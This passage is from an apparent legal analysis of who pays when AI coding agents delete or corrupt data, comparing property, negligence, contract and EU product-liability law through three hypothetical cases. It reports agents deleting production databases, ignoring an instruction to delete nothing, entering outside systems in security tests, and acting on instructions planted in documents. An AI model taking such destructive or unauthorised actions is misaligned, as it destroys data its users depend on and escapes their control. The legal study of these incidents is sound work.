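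The other American claim, trespass to chattels (movable goods), protects the computer. Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. In Intel v Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court decided 4–3 that this was not a trespass, because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. The time that employees spent on the messages did not count. Because the messages left everything on the system intact, the decision is less of an obstacle to claims about lost data than is sometimes thought. A server that has lost its database is much easier to describe as impaired, even if the hardware runs perfectly. Clerk & Lindsell also reports that American courts have fairly consistently treated altering data on a computer as a trespass to the computer.

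### German law and the cloud

German law reaches a similar result through section 823(1) of its Civil Code, under which a person who intentionally or negligently infringes another's ownership must pay for the damage. The Code recognises ownership only of physical objects, so nobody owns data as such. But in 1995 the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe held that deleting data from a storage medium infringes ownership of the medium, because it alters the medium's physical state and impairs the owner's use of it.

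This step was easier than it would be in England because the German rule requires fault. Lord Hoffmann feared making innocent people pay, but a German court that treats deletion as an injury to ownership must still find that the defendant was at least careless. The German approach also suits accidents by agents, where carelessness is much more likely than intent.

A company that stores its database with a cloud provider does not own the disks and usually does not possess them either, which makes it difficult to treat deletion of the data as damage to the company's property. Some German scholars would therefore recognise a right in one's own stored data as one of the "other rights" that section 823(1) also protects. They argue that whether a deletion is wrongful should not depend on who owns the disk. Their opponents reply that data has no clear boundaries or obvious owner, and that the customer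 can rely on the contract with the provider. A criminal provision on altering data can also support a civil claim, but it requires intent, so it seldom helps after an accident.

### The argument that deletion wrongs the owner

Supporters of treating data as property often argue that an owner can control data exclusively, that deletion ends this control, and that whoever deletes the data therefore wrongs the owner.

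The claim about exclusive control holds only for a particular copy of the data. Passwords can keep everyone else out of a company's database, but they can't control what a customer remembers about their own appointment or what a former employee does with an old export. English judges would add that even exclusive control is not possession. That objection comes more from the history of conversion than from any practical difference between the two, and American courts have managed without it.

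Whether deletion ends the owner's control depends on what other copies survive. Suppose a booking company has four identical copies of its records and an agent deletes one. If the property is the copy, the company has lost property, though the damages may be no more than the cost of making another. If the property is the information, the company has lost nothing until the last copy is deleted. PocketOS is a harder example, because the hosting provider still held a copy that the customer could not reach. The information existed throughout, but the customer had no control over any complete, current copy for more than 30 hours. Treating the copy as the property is more sensible, because the owner then has a loss as soon as a copy is deleted, and any backups reduce the damages.

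An argument that depends on loss of control does not cover corruption. If an agent raises every customer's price by mistake, the owner still has full control of the database, but its contents are wrong. An argument based on altering the disk covers corruption as easily as deletion. This is a real weakness in the loss-of-control argument, because harmful writes were at least as common as deletions in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

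Cloud storage weakens the control premise further. The Law Commission noted in 2022 that an email account, as providers normally supply it, exists only through a contract, so the user's rights are against the provider. A managed database customer likewise has control only while the provider honours the contract, and the provider has the technical ability to end that control at any time. Thyroff supports the opposite view, because Nationwide's ownership of the machine did not make Thyroff's records Nationwide's property.

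Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a rule that makes ending someone's control wrongful. In England, under OBG v Allan, a thing can be property and still fall outside conversion. Elsewhere the owner must usually show intent or carelessness, and an owner who allowed the deletion cannot complain of it. The article *Testing the boundaries of conversion* finds no pressing need to extend the tort to intangible property and warns that doing so would create uncertainty in commercial dealings until courts settle its scope. Its caution is useful, but the case for some remedy is stronger when data has vanished than when somebody else is holding it.

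### The three cases

In Case 1 the company has lost its own database, and property law offers it little, wherever it sues. It gave the agent valid credentials and ran it on its own account, so it would struggle to show that the agent's supplier had interfered with its property. The company might instead sue the host and compare it to the registrar in Kremen, which also acted in good faith on a bad request. But the registrar relied on a stranger's forged letter, while the host received a genuine credential that its own customer had issued. If the company owned the disks, a German court could ask whether the supplier had carelessly damaged them, which would depend on how carefully the supplier had designed the agent.

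The clinics in Case 2 do not own the disks that held their records. If the company had been storing paper files for them in England, the 1977 Act would make it liable in conversion for allowing the files to be destroyed in breach of its duty. The clinics cannot use that rule because, under Your Response, nobody can possess a database. In New York, Thyroff would help them establish that the records were theirs, but Nationwide cut off access on purpose, whereas the booking company did not want anything deleted. In Germany, they would need a court to accept the disputed right in stored data. In each jurisdiction, their $150,000 claim is likely to depend on contract and negligence. Because the clinics would have difficulty showing damage to property, the company's claim on its general liability policy is also weaker.

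The stranger in Case 3 has the best property claim if the files were on the stranger's own machine. A German court could treat the deletion as an injury to the machine's owner if the company had been careless. In California, deleted files that cost $30,000 to restore are much stronger evidence of harm to a computer than Hamidi's emails were. In England, the stranger could argue trespass to the disk, which the textbook supports, though there is no decision yet on similar facts. The company's best answer in England and California would be that it never intended to enter the system, let alone delete anything from it. If the stranger's files were on rented cloud storage, the claim would be nearly as uncertain as the clinics' claim.

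## Negligence and contract: who owes compensation for the loss

Because property law protects ordinary data unevenly, most people who lose data to an agent will have to rely on contract or negligence. A contract claim works only against someone who made a promise and broke it. Negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm through a lack of reasonable care, does not require a contract. But courts have long restricted negligence claims for purely financial harm, and the loss of a database often looks purely financial.

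### Why courts refuse claims for money alone

In Spartan Steel v Martin (1972), workmen digging up an English road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The power cut spoiled one batch of metal in the furnace and kept the factory from melting four more. The Court of Appeal awarded the owner £368 for the spoiled metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused the £1,767 of lost profit on the other four batches. That profit was pure economic loss because it did not follow from damage to the owner's property. One of the three judges dissented because he considered the lost profit on all five batches equally foreseeable.

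The majority worried that one careless act can cost thousands of businesses money, and thought businesses could protect themselves in other ways, such as insurance. As a result, if a court classifies a database as property, its owner can claim the cost of restoring it and the income that depended on it, but otherwise a negligence claim for either will usually fail.

English courts make an exception where the defendant has taken on responsibility for a task and the claimant relies on them, as clients rely on an accountant. Since Henderson v Merrett Syndicates (1994), claimants have been able to use this exception even against someone they have a contract with. The clinics in Case 2 could argue that the booking company took on responsibility for their records. The stranger in Case 3 could not use the exception, because they never relied on the company.

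### The product itself and other property

American courts also apply an economic loss rule to products that fail. In East River v Transamerica Delaval (1986), a case about ships' turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot sue the manufacturer in negligence when a product damages only itself, and has to rely on the contract. The buyer can sue if the product damages "other property". In Saratoga Fishing v Martinac (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank, and the Court treated the nets, skiff and spare parts that its first user had added as other property. Both were maritime cases, but many state courts reason in the same way.

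Most American courts that have considered data on failed disks and servers have refused to call it other property, although records that a business enters into a database look rather like the nets. In Transport Corporation of America v IBM (1994), for example, a federal appeals court rejected the argument for data on a trucking company's failed disk drive. Courts usually reason that anyone who buys storage knows what its failure would mean and can bargain over the risk. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1997) took a similar view of microchips that a faulty machine had destroyed during programming. The claimant had ordered programmed chips from another firm, so its complaint was that it had lost the benefit of that bargain.

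When a disk fails, the lost data was stored on the product itself. An agent can delete data in a database that its maker did not supply, so the argument that the data is "other property" should be stronger against the agent's maker than against the disk's seller. The argument still requires a court to accept that data is property.

### Recent decisions on lost data

In February 2026, a Massachusetts trial judge found that the complete loss of a company's data was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage", even though the company later recovered it. Calvary Design Team had bought cloud storage from Wasabi and advice from a consultant, Winslow. According to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*, an attacker deleted all of Calvary's cloud data, and Calvary paid a $4 million ransom to get it back. The defendants relied on cases about stolen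 data, but the judge found those cases different because the owners still had their data and had lost only some of its value. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the ruling.

The ruling allows Calvary's negligence claims to proceed but does not decide them, and neither defendant had disputed that data can be property. It also emphasises complete loss, which limits its use where data is altered rather than lost. If an agent raises every customer's price by 10 per cent, the owner still has a full database but it is worth less, which is closer to the stolen-data cases.

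New Hampshire's highest court reached the opposite result in *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020). Mentis, an engineering firm, paid an IT company $15,864 a year for services that included data backup. A disk controller malfunctioned and corrupted some of Mentis's data, which was permanently lost because the IT company had not backed it up properly. Mentis estimated its loss in the millions of dollars. The court rejected the negligence claim because the duty to make backups came only from the contract, and a party cannot use negligence law to get more than it bargained for. On that reasoning, proving that its data was property would not have helped Mentis. The Massachusetts judge, by contrast, allowed a claim for carelessness in performing a contract.

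Claimants who lose only access, or only secrecy, fare worse in seeking compensation. White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* describes a car dealership that could not use its software after an attack on the supplier, CDK Global. The court treated the loss as purely economic and left the dealership with only a contract claim. Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Panel Affirms Trial Court’s Dismissal Of Health Data Breach Case* (2026) reports a similar result for stolen health data.

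The dealership's insurer brought the Illinois case through subrogation, an insurer's right to pursue whoever caused a loss it has paid for. *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers’ Subrogation Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Delaware's Supreme Court revived claims of this kind against Blackbaud, a data host hit by ransomware. A supplier whose agent deletes a customer's data may therefore be sued by the customer's insurer, which has more money and patience for a lawsuit than the customer does.

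### Software is not a legal person

If an employee of the booking company accidentally wiped the clinics' records, the company would be vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness, even if it had trained and supervised them well. Vicarious liability does not extend to AI agents, because one person can be vicariously liable only for another person, and AI is not a legal person in any of the jurisdictions discussed here. Whittaker makes this point about English law in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. He belonged to the expert group behind the main English guidance on the subject, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published the guidance in July 2026, and it does not bind judges.

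A claimant therefore has to trace the deletion to something a person or company did carelessly. The clinics are worse off when the company replaces a clerk with an agent, because they must now prove that somebody was at fault in choosing, configuring or supervising it. The company is still vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly gave the agent its access, which reduces this disadvantage. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, also stay with the organisation whatever tools or contractors it uses.

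Defendants have tried to exploit the lack of a human actor. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and the tribunal rejected the idea. California's legislators went further with Assembly Bill 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). The resulting section 1714.46 of the Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

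California Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", which clearly covers an agent with access to a database.

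AB 316 creates no new claim and does not remove the economic loss rule. Claimants must still prove a lack of ordinary care under California's general negligence rule, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarised when considering the bill. Defendants may still present any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was at fault.

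Courts will have trouble separating the forbidden argument, that the agent acted on its own, from the permitted ones. A company whose agent deleted a database in an unheard-of way is allowed to argue that the event was unforeseeable, but its evidence will largely be that the agent acted unpredictably on its own. A sensible reading would let the company show what it could have known and prevented, without letting it use the agent's independence as an excuse. Even then, reports of deletions since July 2025 make it hard to argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

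### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable loss. English courts usually judge professionals by whether a responsible body of their profession would have acted in the same way.

In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for breach, under which a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a backup beyond the agent's reach would have cost the company in Case 1 $600 a year. Against a possible loss of $100,000, the backup was worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss exceeded 0.6 per cent. Nobody has published reliable figures for that chance, so a court would have to rely on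 expert evidence and official guidance, such as the six agencies' advice never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is harder to show with agents because the same task can end differently each time. An expert might run an agent 100 times with the narrower credential that the claimant says the company should have used. If the agent still deleted the data in 60 runs, the claimant would probably lose, because the ordinary test requires a likelihood of more than 50 per cent that the narrower credential would have prevented the loss.

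The taskforce expects judges to find ways to decide claims despite missing evidence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, reports that courts may draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep records, and that simulations comparing different safeguards could serve as evidence. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) adds that one of several wrongdoers may be liable for materially contributing to the damage, even if its carelessness alone would not have caused it. That could help an owner whose loss happened only because an agent had weak safeguards and a host erased backups on request.

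### Whose carelessness counts

The company that used the agent is the easiest party to claim against. Whittaker expects English courts to hold careless users of AI liable for foreseeable harm. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to vet a system or oversee its output. A developer who switched off the approval prompts and left a token with unrestricted access in a shared folder would have a weak defence.

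The maker of the agent decides which tools it has, when it stops to ask, and which commands it blocks. Under English law, developers of narrow applications probably owe a duty of care to people their errors will foreseeably harm, while developers of general-purpose models probably do not owe one for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. A coding agent falls in between, because it can do almost anything on a computer but its maker knows that customers connect it to databases. A firm that supplies only the underlying model has a better defence. Anthropic could not rely on that distinction for Claude Code, because it makes both the agent and the model.

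The taskforce also suggests that an application developer who has issued updates to deal with known risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman calls this surprising, since it seems to punish developers for trying to prevent harm, but notes that a developer who issues no updates risks breaching any duty it does owe. The rules of evidence in American federal courts protect safety improvements more directly, by stopping a claimant from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. A claimant there could not cite Replit's decision to separate its databases as proof that the company had been negligent before.

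A cloud provider will reply that it did what a valid credential told it to do. The customer's best answer is that the service was badly designed, for instance because one request erased the backups along with the data, or because the token's powers were unclear. Railway now delays deletions, which suggests that this precaution is practical. But most duties between a provider and its customer come from their contract, so in a state that follows Mentis the customer would have to show that the provider broke a specific promise.

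Sources differ on liability for agents that work with little supervision. Whittaker expects developers and deployers to be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce accepts courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both could be right, since the company that chose to run an agent unattended is easier to blame than the provider that sold it.

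### Missing backups

In England, the court reduces the damages by a share it thinks fair if the owner was careless, for example by keeping no backup. Germany's Civil Code has a similar rule on shared fault. Most American states also divide the loss, but in a few, any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim.

The size of the reduction depends on how a court describes the failure. If a proper backup would have cut the loss in Case 1 from $100,000 to $20,000, a court might treat the other $80,000 as avoidable and award only $20,000. Or it might follow the English cases on seat belts. In Froom v Butcher (1975), the Court of Appeal suggested deducting 25 per cent if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether and 15 per cent if it would have made the injury much less severe, because the careless driver still caused the accident. By that analogy, the owner would recover about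 $85,000. A software company that neglects backups probably deserves less sympathy than a passenger without a belt, so the award could well fall between $20,000 and $85,000.

An owner who paid the defendant to make the backups, as Mentis did, is not careless in the same way. The clinics in Case 2 could also argue that they relied on the booking company. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce considers non-commercial users less likely to be at fault.

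### What suppliers' terms exclude

Contracts often determine how much compensation is available before anyone argues about negligence. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms excluded indirect and consequential damages, including lost data, and limited either side's liability for most claims to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for individual users excluded damages for lost data and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' payments for the service. GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding agent, also disclaimed liability for lost data in its general terms. Suppliers revise such terms often, so a claimant needs the version that applied when the loss happened.

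A cap based on fees is far smaller than the losses an agent can cause. If the company in Case 1 paid $200 a month for its agent, a 12-month cap would limit its claim to $2,400.

A clause excluding consequential damages can bar most of a claim even if the contract doesn't cap liability. The contract in Mentis excluded consequential damages, giving loss of data as an example. The court defined direct damages as the value of the promised service and held that the cost of recreating the data was consequential. Mentis received $40,000. English judges have traditionally read "consequential loss" more narrowly, as loss arising from special circumstances, so they may well treat ordinary restoration costs as direct unless the clause also names lost data.

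American courts usually enforce clauses between businesses that limit damages. The New Hampshire court distinguished a Florida case in which the clause had left the buyer with no meaningful remedy, because Mentis could still claim direct damages. California courts will not enforce a limit on damages for wilful injury, but this rule seldom helps a customer whose data was lost by accident.

European legislators have given courts more power to intervene. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in standard terms must show that the limit is reasonable, and judges consider whether the business could have insured the risk. The Act may not help an English company that has accepted Californian law in a supplier's terms. In England, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also requires a trader to repair or pay for damage that its digital content causes to a consumer's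 other digital content, if reasonable care would have prevented the damage. Any term that restricts the consumer's right to this remedy must be fair.

Consumers throughout the EU can challenge unfair standard terms. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and generally do not let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence, a serious departure from ordinary care. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, contains a similar rule for terms that one business imposes on another. That rule covers only terms about data access, use and related obligations, so its effect on a coding agent's licence is uncertain.

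### Delta v CrowdStrike

The closest large dispute over faulty software concerns an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out for its Falcon program on 19 July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage caused Delta Air Lines to cancel 7,000 flights (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to the news site 2LT.

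On 16 May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to continue. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update all at once and without minimal testing. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge found these allegations sufficient for a claim of gross negligence, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She also let a claim for computer trespass proceed.

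News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters wrote that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* wrote that the judge had dismissed most of it. The more important dispute is over the contract's cap on damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects it to limit any damages to single-digit millions, but Georgia courts do not normally let such a clause protect a party from its own gross negligence. Most of the $500 million may therefore depend on whether Delta can prove more than ordinary carelessness.

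CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report, records that the parties were still gathering evidence in March 2026. By then CrowdStrike had spent about $178 million, net of insurance, on the incident and related matters over two financial years. Passengers had also sued CrowdStrike, with which they had no contract. A federal court dismissed their claims because federal airline law overrides state law on airline services, and they appealed. That ground applies only to claims about airline services, so it would not bar a claim by the stranger in Case 3.

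An agent's user is in a weaker position than Delta in one respect. Delta says CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent, whereas the company in Case 1 started the agent and gave it the credentials. But a supplier that kept selling an agent after repeated reports of deletions, without adding a basic safeguard, could face the same allegation of gross negligence.

### Personal data

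If the lost records are about people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of how they were lost. It defines a personal data breach to include "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data. A company therefore suffers a breach if it accidentally deletes its customers' details or an AI agent corrupts them, even if no outsider sees them. The UK has kept the same definition.

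In Case 2 the clinics decide why and how to use their clients' details, which makes them "controllers", and the booking company is their "processor". A cat's vaccination date becomes personal data when the record names the cat's owner. The company must tell the clinics about a breach without undue delay. Each clinic must then notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must also tell its clients if the risk is high. A deletion that the company reverses from a backup within an hour would rarely require a notice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

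The GDPR also requires appropriate security, including the ability to restore data promptly after an incident, so inadequate backups can be an infringement in themselves. People who suffer financial loss or distress from an infringement can claim compensation. The EU's Court of Justice has held that they must show actual damage, though it need not be serious. It has also held that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, so claimants avoid the hardest part of a negligence case. A client who has to rebook a vaccination will seldom have much to claim, and the clinics cannot use this right to recover their own business losses.

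### The three cases

The company in Case 1 will probably bear most of its $100,000 loss. Its contract with the agent's supplier may limit its compensation to a year's fees, and in a state that follows Mentis it cannot get around the contract by suing in negligence. Even where it can sue in negligence, the supplier will point out that the company issued the credentials and kept no backup. The company has a stronger claim if the supplier broke a specific promise, for example that the agent could not change production data, or if German law governs the contract and the supplier was grossly careless.

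In Case 2 the clinics would most naturally claim the $150,000 under their contract with the company. If the contract excludes consequential damages, an American court may well award them little more than the value of the service they paid for. An English court would ask whether the exclusion was reasonable, and might doubt it if the clinics had no choice of terms and the company could have insured the risk cheaply. If the exclusion failed, the company could owe the clinics $150,000 while its own claim against the supplier stayed capped at $2,400. A&O Shearman calls firms in this position, between customers and model developers, the "squeezed middle".

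No contract limits the stranger's claim in Case 3, so neither the company nor the agent's maker can rely on a liability cap. The stranger has to show that the company owed them a duty of care. Agents have entered outside systems in security tests, which makes it harder for the company to call such an intrusion unforeseeable. The economic loss rule is the main obstacle to recovering the $30,000. The stranger has a good chance of overcoming it in Germany, or before a court that follows the Massachusetts ruling. In England, the claim probably depends on whether the court treats the erased files as damage to the stranger's disk.

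## Strict liability: when the agent is a defective product

Someone who sues in negligence has to show that a person or company was careless, which is hard when nobody chose the deletion. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, however careful the maker was. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

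The EU has had a strict liability rule for defective products since 1985, when products were mostly physical, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that rule. It requires member states to change their own law and forbids them to give victims more or less protection than it sets out.

### Software as a product

The Directive defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. Recital 13, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, adds that the method of supply makes no difference. A coding agent is therefore a product whether customers install it on a laptop or use it through a browser. The recital also mentions AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers.

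The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in it. The Directive also does not treat information as a product, so if a chatbot recommends a destructive command and the user runs it, the maker can argue that the harm came from information. That argument is much weaker for an agent that runs the command itself, since recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

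More than one firm may be liable. The agent that deleted the PocketOS data combined Cursor's program with Anthropic's model. Under the Directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The component maker is not liable if the defect came from the other firm's design or instructions. If a maker is based outside the EU, as most makers of well-known agents are, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

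### The start date and weekly updates

The new rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The Directive originally applied the new rules to products launched "after 9 December 2026" and the old rules to those launched before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, corrected this error.

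An agent launched in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Recital 40 treats a substantial modification as a new launch, even if it results from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, an update is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

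A weekly release that only fixes bugs would not meet this test, but an update that lets a chat assistant run commands on the user's computer for the first time probably would. An update that replaces the underlying model with a stronger one is harder to classify, because the agent's advertised purpose stays the same while it attempts more. The test gives makers an odd incentive to write a very broad first risk assessment, since a change they foresaw does not count.

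It is also unclear whether the new rules apply when a customer first subscribes on 10 December 2026 to an agent launched in 2025. Each kettle reaches the market separately, so one first sold that day comes under the new rules even if the model is old. But subscribers to an online agent may all be using one product that reached the market long before.

Once the new rules apply, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after launch. It cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software it still controls, and being able to send updates is enough for control. So a maker could not rely on this defence if one of its own updates made its agent defective.

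### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced that week that the act had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The government's bill follows the Directive closely, and the government calls it the first comprehensive reform of this law since 1989 (Bundesregierung 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software fault leads to compensation.

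Austria is late in implementing the Directive. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), an article by an Austrian software maker, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and public consultation ended on 12 November. On 4 December parliament's website still showed no government bill. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so until Austria acts, a victim there would have to rely on the Austrian statute of 1988 or seek compensation from the state for its delay. Courts must read that statute in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. Januschewsky advises software makers to act as though the new law already applied.

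### Is an agent that disobeys defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive separates safety from fitness for use, so an agent that writes slow code is merely a poor product, while one that wipes the user's disk may be unsafe. Courts must assess what the public at large is entitled to expect in light of all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning.

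If a user tells an agent to tidy a folder and delete nothing, and the agent deletes the folder, the agent is arguably defective because people are entitled to expect software not to destroy what they have told it to keep. The deletion happened in ordinary use, and the maker's design allowed it. Recital 32 supports this argument by providing that a maker who "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for harm that the behaviour causes.

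The legal weight of recital 32 is uncertain. Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but cannot override them, and Article 7 still requires a defect. The relevant sentence also follows a passage about products that learn after launch. A maker could argue that the recital doesn't cover the many agents whose model stays fixed between releases, even though their output varies from one run to the next. The wider reading is probably better, because the recital rests on a legitimate expectation that software will be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and users expect this whether or not the model is still learning.

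The maker might also object that everyone knows agents make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect perfection. This has some force, since the public doesn't call every car that crashes defective. But the test is what people are entitled to expect, which is more than a prediction of what will happen. An agent that deletes files once in a million sessions, after several safeguards have failed, might meet that standard. One that can empty a folder without asking and has no way to undo the deletion seems much less likely to. A court would need failure rates to draw the line, and nobody outside the companies has them.

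In practice, the maker's most likely defence is that the user misconfigured the agent, for example by giving it the whole disk when it needed one folder, or by switching off the approval prompts. Under the Directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. Zhong and colleagues found that many users approve every request without reading it, so makers can hardly call that unforeseeable. If a user deliberately turns on an option labelled as dangerous, the product may still be defective, but a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault.

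Warnings give the maker only limited protection. They count as part of the product's presentation, so a cautiously described test version creates lower expectations than an agent advertised as safe to leave alone overnight. But under recital 31, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A maker also cannot reduce what it owes because an outsider contributed to the damage, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the agent read.

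### Evidence and contracts

The victim of a deletion usually knows what disappeared but little about why. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which for an agent might include the maker's logs, test results and earlier complaints. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The maker can also ask for evidence, and would want the user's instructions and permission settings.

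Article 10 then makes proof easier through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent deleting a folder after being told to delete nothing looks similar, unless the instruction was ambiguous.

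If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the case is technically complex, they need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. This burden is lighter than the ordinary test of causation in negligence.

Article 15 prevents a maker from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the victim, and recital 56 also rules out financial ceilings in national law. A clause capping damages at $100 or a year's fees would have no effect on a strict liability claim.

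### Family photographs and a client's files

Article 6 adds the "destruction or corruption of data" to the damage that can be compensated, as long as the data is not used for professional purposes. Claimants therefore do not have to argue that their files are property, and the rule covers an agent that overwrites files with wrong contents as well as one that deletes them.

A retired teacher asks an agent launched in 2027 to sort 20,000 family photographs. It deletes them, and a recovery firm gets them back for €900. If the agent was defective, she can claim the €900. The German bill lets her demand the money instead of letting the maker try to restore the photographs. If she could have downloaded them free from a backup, recital 20 suggests that she has no material loss to claim for.

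If the photographs are gone for good, she may receive less than if she had been able to recover them, because she has no recovery bill to claim and family pictures have no market price. The Directive allows compensation for non-material loss, such as distress, only as far as national law does. German law generally gives none for the loss of things with sentimental value, while French courts have been more generous. Under strict liability, the maker may therefore be liable for the most painful kind of private data loss but owe very little compensation.

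A freelance translator who loses a client's files in the same way can bring a claim as an individual, but he gets nothing for the files under the Directive because they were professional data. The rule for physical property is less strict. If a defective product ruins a laptop that he uses for both work and private letters, he can claim for the laptop, because the Directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. But it excludes data that has any professional use, and the reason given in recital 22 is the risk of too many lawsuits.

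He might argue instead that the agent damaged his disk, relying on the German view that deleting data injures the owner of the storage medium. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make the exclusion for professional data pointless. If his own holiday pictures were on the same disk, he should be able to claim for those, though the court would have to separate them from his work files. The hardest files to classify are those that one person uses for work and another uses privately. A wedding photographer's only copy of a couple's pictures is professional data to the photographer, but the couple would call it private, and the Directive does not specify whose use counts.

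### The three cases under the Directive

The Directive does not cover the losses in Cases 1 and 2. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the booking company. The Directive also excludes professional data, so a sole trader running the same business could not claim for the database either. The clinics in Case 2 are excluded for the same reasons, and a vet who practises alone in her own name is excluded because her data is professional. The cats' owners are natural persons, but the appointment records are the clinics' professional data, and the Directive does not cover pure economic loss. None of the $250,000 in Case 2 is recoverable under the Directive.

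Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped businesses by making it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Businesses can still bring claims in contract and negligence, which the new rules do not affect.

If the stranger in Case 3 is a private person and the files were private, they can claim the $30,000 from the agent's maker even if they never bought anything from it. They might also have a strict liability claim against the booking company. Buying and using an agent does not make a company a manufacturer, but the Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a company can put a product into service by using it commercially. A company that built its own agent around a rented model could therefore be strictly liable for what the agent does to private individuals.

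### Britain and the United States

British law still follows the 1985 model. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and electricity, and lawyers generally doubt that this includes software downloaded or used through a browser. The Act compensates for damage to property meant for private use if the loss exceeds £275. The retired teacher would have to persuade a British court that the agent was goods and that her photographs were property. She would have a stronger claim under the consumer's right to compensation for damage to digital content, although that right applies only if the trader failed to take reasonable care.

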